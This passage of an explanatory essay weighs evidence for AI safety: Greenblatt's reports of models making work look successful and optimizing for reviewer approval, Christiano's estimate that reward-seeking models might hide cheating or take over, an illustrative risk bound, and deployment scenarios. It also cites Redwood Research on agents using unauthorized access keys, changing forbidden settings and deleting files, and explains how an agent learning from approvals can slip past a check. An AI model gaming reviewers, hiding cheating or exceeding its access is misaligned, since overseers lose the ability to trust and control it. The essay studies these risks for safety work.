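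Greenblatt didn't think these models had coherent hidden goals. The most likely cause of their behavior was training that rewarded work for looking successful. Greenblatt often gave models unusually difficult tasks, so most users would probably see less of this behavior. But Anthropic's audits and Greenblatt's tasks gave very different impressions of the same model, and hard research tasks are more like Greenblatt's.

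Using other models as reviewers helped, but not enough. Where the problems were worst, Greenblatt's combination of special instructions and reviewers fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less well when the system had been using reviews to decide what to do next, as one would expect if it was optimizing for their approval. Greenblatt thought such behavior had a 70% chance of being much rarer within a year on similar tasks, but expected it to persist on questions where experts disagree and nobody can run a test. Greenblatt's worry is close to Wentworth's, though Greenblatt is more hopeful that some employees will notice the problem and that countermeasures will help.

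Leike answers part of this argument by saying that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, and people can still read and understand what a model at their own level does. Leike also argues that researchers can measure progress in many areas, for example by the performance gap recovered. But a good score may not carry over to real use, and one of the AI agents' top-scoring methods produced no clear improvement in Anthropic's production training.

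Leike admits that work on current models is alignment "on easy mode" and that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* notes that human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Even writing code for an experiment involves many small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't isolate the risky judgments and check only those.

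In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, similarly considers most current models pretty well aligned. Hubinger told Transformer that the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use existing methods to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. This estimate covers only whether the methods can work. Developers might still apply workable methods badly, and if the methods fail, someone might find a replacement or governments might agree to stop development.

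Christiano's 20–30% estimate doesn't apply directly to someone who has ruled out scheming, because the reasons for it include both scheming and reward seeking. A model that cares only about reward on its current task may learn to avoid penalties by hiding its cheating. A powerful enough model might stop people from detecting the cheating or regaining control. Christiano didn't say how much of the estimate comes from scheming and how much from reward seeking. Since Wheaton's estimate leaves out models that pursue reward directly, someone can accept Wheaton's estimate and still take the reward-seeking part of Christiano's argument seriously.

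Christiano also warned that existing methods might fail together. If capable models learn to game their training no matter how developers set it up, every method that adjusts the training will fail. If people can't recognize harmful behavior even when an AI points it out, several kinds of monitoring fail at once. Better detection would reveal the problem but might leave developers with no good way to fix it.

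One commenter objected that existing methods don't align even current systems, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will keep working. Christiano replied that current models are not yet likely to take over and that developers could push the methods much harder. He called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's, because better use of existing methods might be enough.

### A combined bound

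Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The developer estimates the chance that each of four problems will cause a serious failure that testing missed: 1% for scheming, 10% for undetected label errors, 5% for unmeasured rare failures and 5% for distribution shift. These numbers are only illustrative, and the last three cover failures that scheming didn't cause. The chance of at least one such failure can't be greater than the sum:

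1% + 10% + 5% + 5% = 21%.

Ruling out scheming lowers the upper limit on the chance of at least one problem to 20%. If the problems were independent, that chance would be 19.6% with scheming and 18.8% without it. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 10% with or without scheming.

| Assumptions | Scheming | Label errors | Rare failures | Distribution shift | Total, at most | Without scheming |
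|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 21% | 20% |
| People can check nearly every answer | 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Scheming is much likelier | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| The other problems are nearly solved | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

With the starting numbers, halving the risk from label errors lowers the limit by five points, compared with one point for ruling out scheming. In the bottom row, the same 1% chance of scheming makes up two-thirds of the total, so protecting against scheming becomes the most valuable improvement. A low probability of scheming is therefore a good reason to neglect it only while the other risks are larger or easier to reduce.

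The bound doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. A 20% chance of having to correct some bad product descriptions may be acceptable, while a 1.5% chance of losing a hospital's records is not. The bound also treats the four estimates as known, and label errors are especially hard to estimate because the developer's own evaluators can't see them.

### A chat assistant with checkable answers

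Typical-case evidence is enough for an assistant that answers customers' questions from a product manual. Staff can look up the right answer, a mistake usually costs no more than a refund, and the developer can correct the model within days.

The company should take a random sample of recent questions and have staff check the assistant's answers against the manual without seeing how customers rated them. If it can tolerate one serious mistake per 1,000 answers, checking about 3,000 answers and finding no serious mistakes would be enough by the rule of three. It should sample the answers that customers actually receive, after any selection among candidate answers, and sample separately from small groups of customers for whom a mistake would do more harm. It should repeat the test when the model or the customers change.

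Developers still lack a reliable way to find kinds of failure that nobody thought to check for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. They can use automated audits to look for these failures, but they don't know what share the audits find. For this product, complaints and spot checks should reveal most of the remaining failures before they do much harm. If customers began asking the same assistant whether a chest pain was serious, staff could no longer look up the correct answer and one mistake could be fatal, so the earlier test results would not be enough.

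### A system whose research reviewers can't verify

A company might use an AI system's alignment research to decide whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear answers, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks on which experts may disagree. The most dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One example may be deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behavior in use.

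Reviewers may also miss mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Science usually corrects its errors eventually, as physicists did when experiments led them to abandon the idea that light travels through an "aether". But a company that releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

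If other people can check a result by running the system's code or repeating an experiment, that check is enough for that result. But reviewers' approval is not enough to justify a release that depends on conclusions they can't verify. Developers can still measure how good the reviewers are. They can give the system problems that researchers solved after its training data ended, or have non-experts review its work and compare their verdicts with those of experts. They can also plant errors in a set of papers and count how many the reviewers find. Even if reviewers find 95 of 100 planted errors, a system that has learned from their approval is likely to make mistakes that resemble the five they missed.

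Developers still lack a way to get correct judgments on questions that people can't check, and to combine those judgments when they share assumptions. They could train the system on easier tasks and hope it does well on the hard ones, but they would then need a way to predict whether it will. They could also break a hard question into parts, as debate does. Some parts would still be fuzzy, so this helps only if people can judge those parts better than the original question.

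Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could examine closely. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those results, and its accuracy would determine the score. Reviewers would have much less to read, but this method wouldn't expose a mistake that all the original papers share, because the score rewards agreement with their conclusions.

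### An agent that can take irreversible actions

An agent that manages a company's servers might delete the only copy of a database even if it has no hidden goal. Redwood Research describes models that, to finish difficult tasks, used access keys they shouldn't have, changed settings they had been told to leave alone, or deleted files. Staff may be able to tell immediately that such an action was wrong, but only after the harm has been done.

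Barak cites commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights and took decades to become that safe. To show by testing alone that an agent fails no more than once in 16 million tasks, a developer would need about 48 million realistic tests without a failure. Barak thinks high-stakes systems should be able to follow their rules as reliably as their use requires, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to achieve this.

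The company can rely on evidence about its own safeguards for actions it can block or undo. If the agent has no access to the backups, it can't delete them, whether it is careless, confused or scheming. The company has to test the access controls, including ways the agent might get around them, and practice restoring the database. This worst-case method covers a narrow class of failures and doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

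Some actions, such as paying a stranger, are irreversible even with good safeguards. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 large payments a year, and the company will accept one ruinous mistake in 1,000 years. The agent's failure rate must then be below one in 100 million, and showing this would take about 300 million tests without a failure. If a separate approval step catches all but one in 1,000 of the agent's mistakes, the agent's own failure rate only has to be below one in 100,000, and 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough. But if the agent learns from which payments get approved, its remaining mistakes will increasingly be ones that the approval step misses, and 300,000 tests will no longer be enough.

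Researchers lack a way to estimate and limit very rare failures in long, realistic tasks, using a detector that recognizes a ruinous action before the agent takes it. Existing estimation methods work mostly on short outputs or artificial inputs. Until a better method exists, a person should approve each irreversible action individually, with enough time and information to find a mistake. If there are too many actions for that, the company should give the agent fewer powers.
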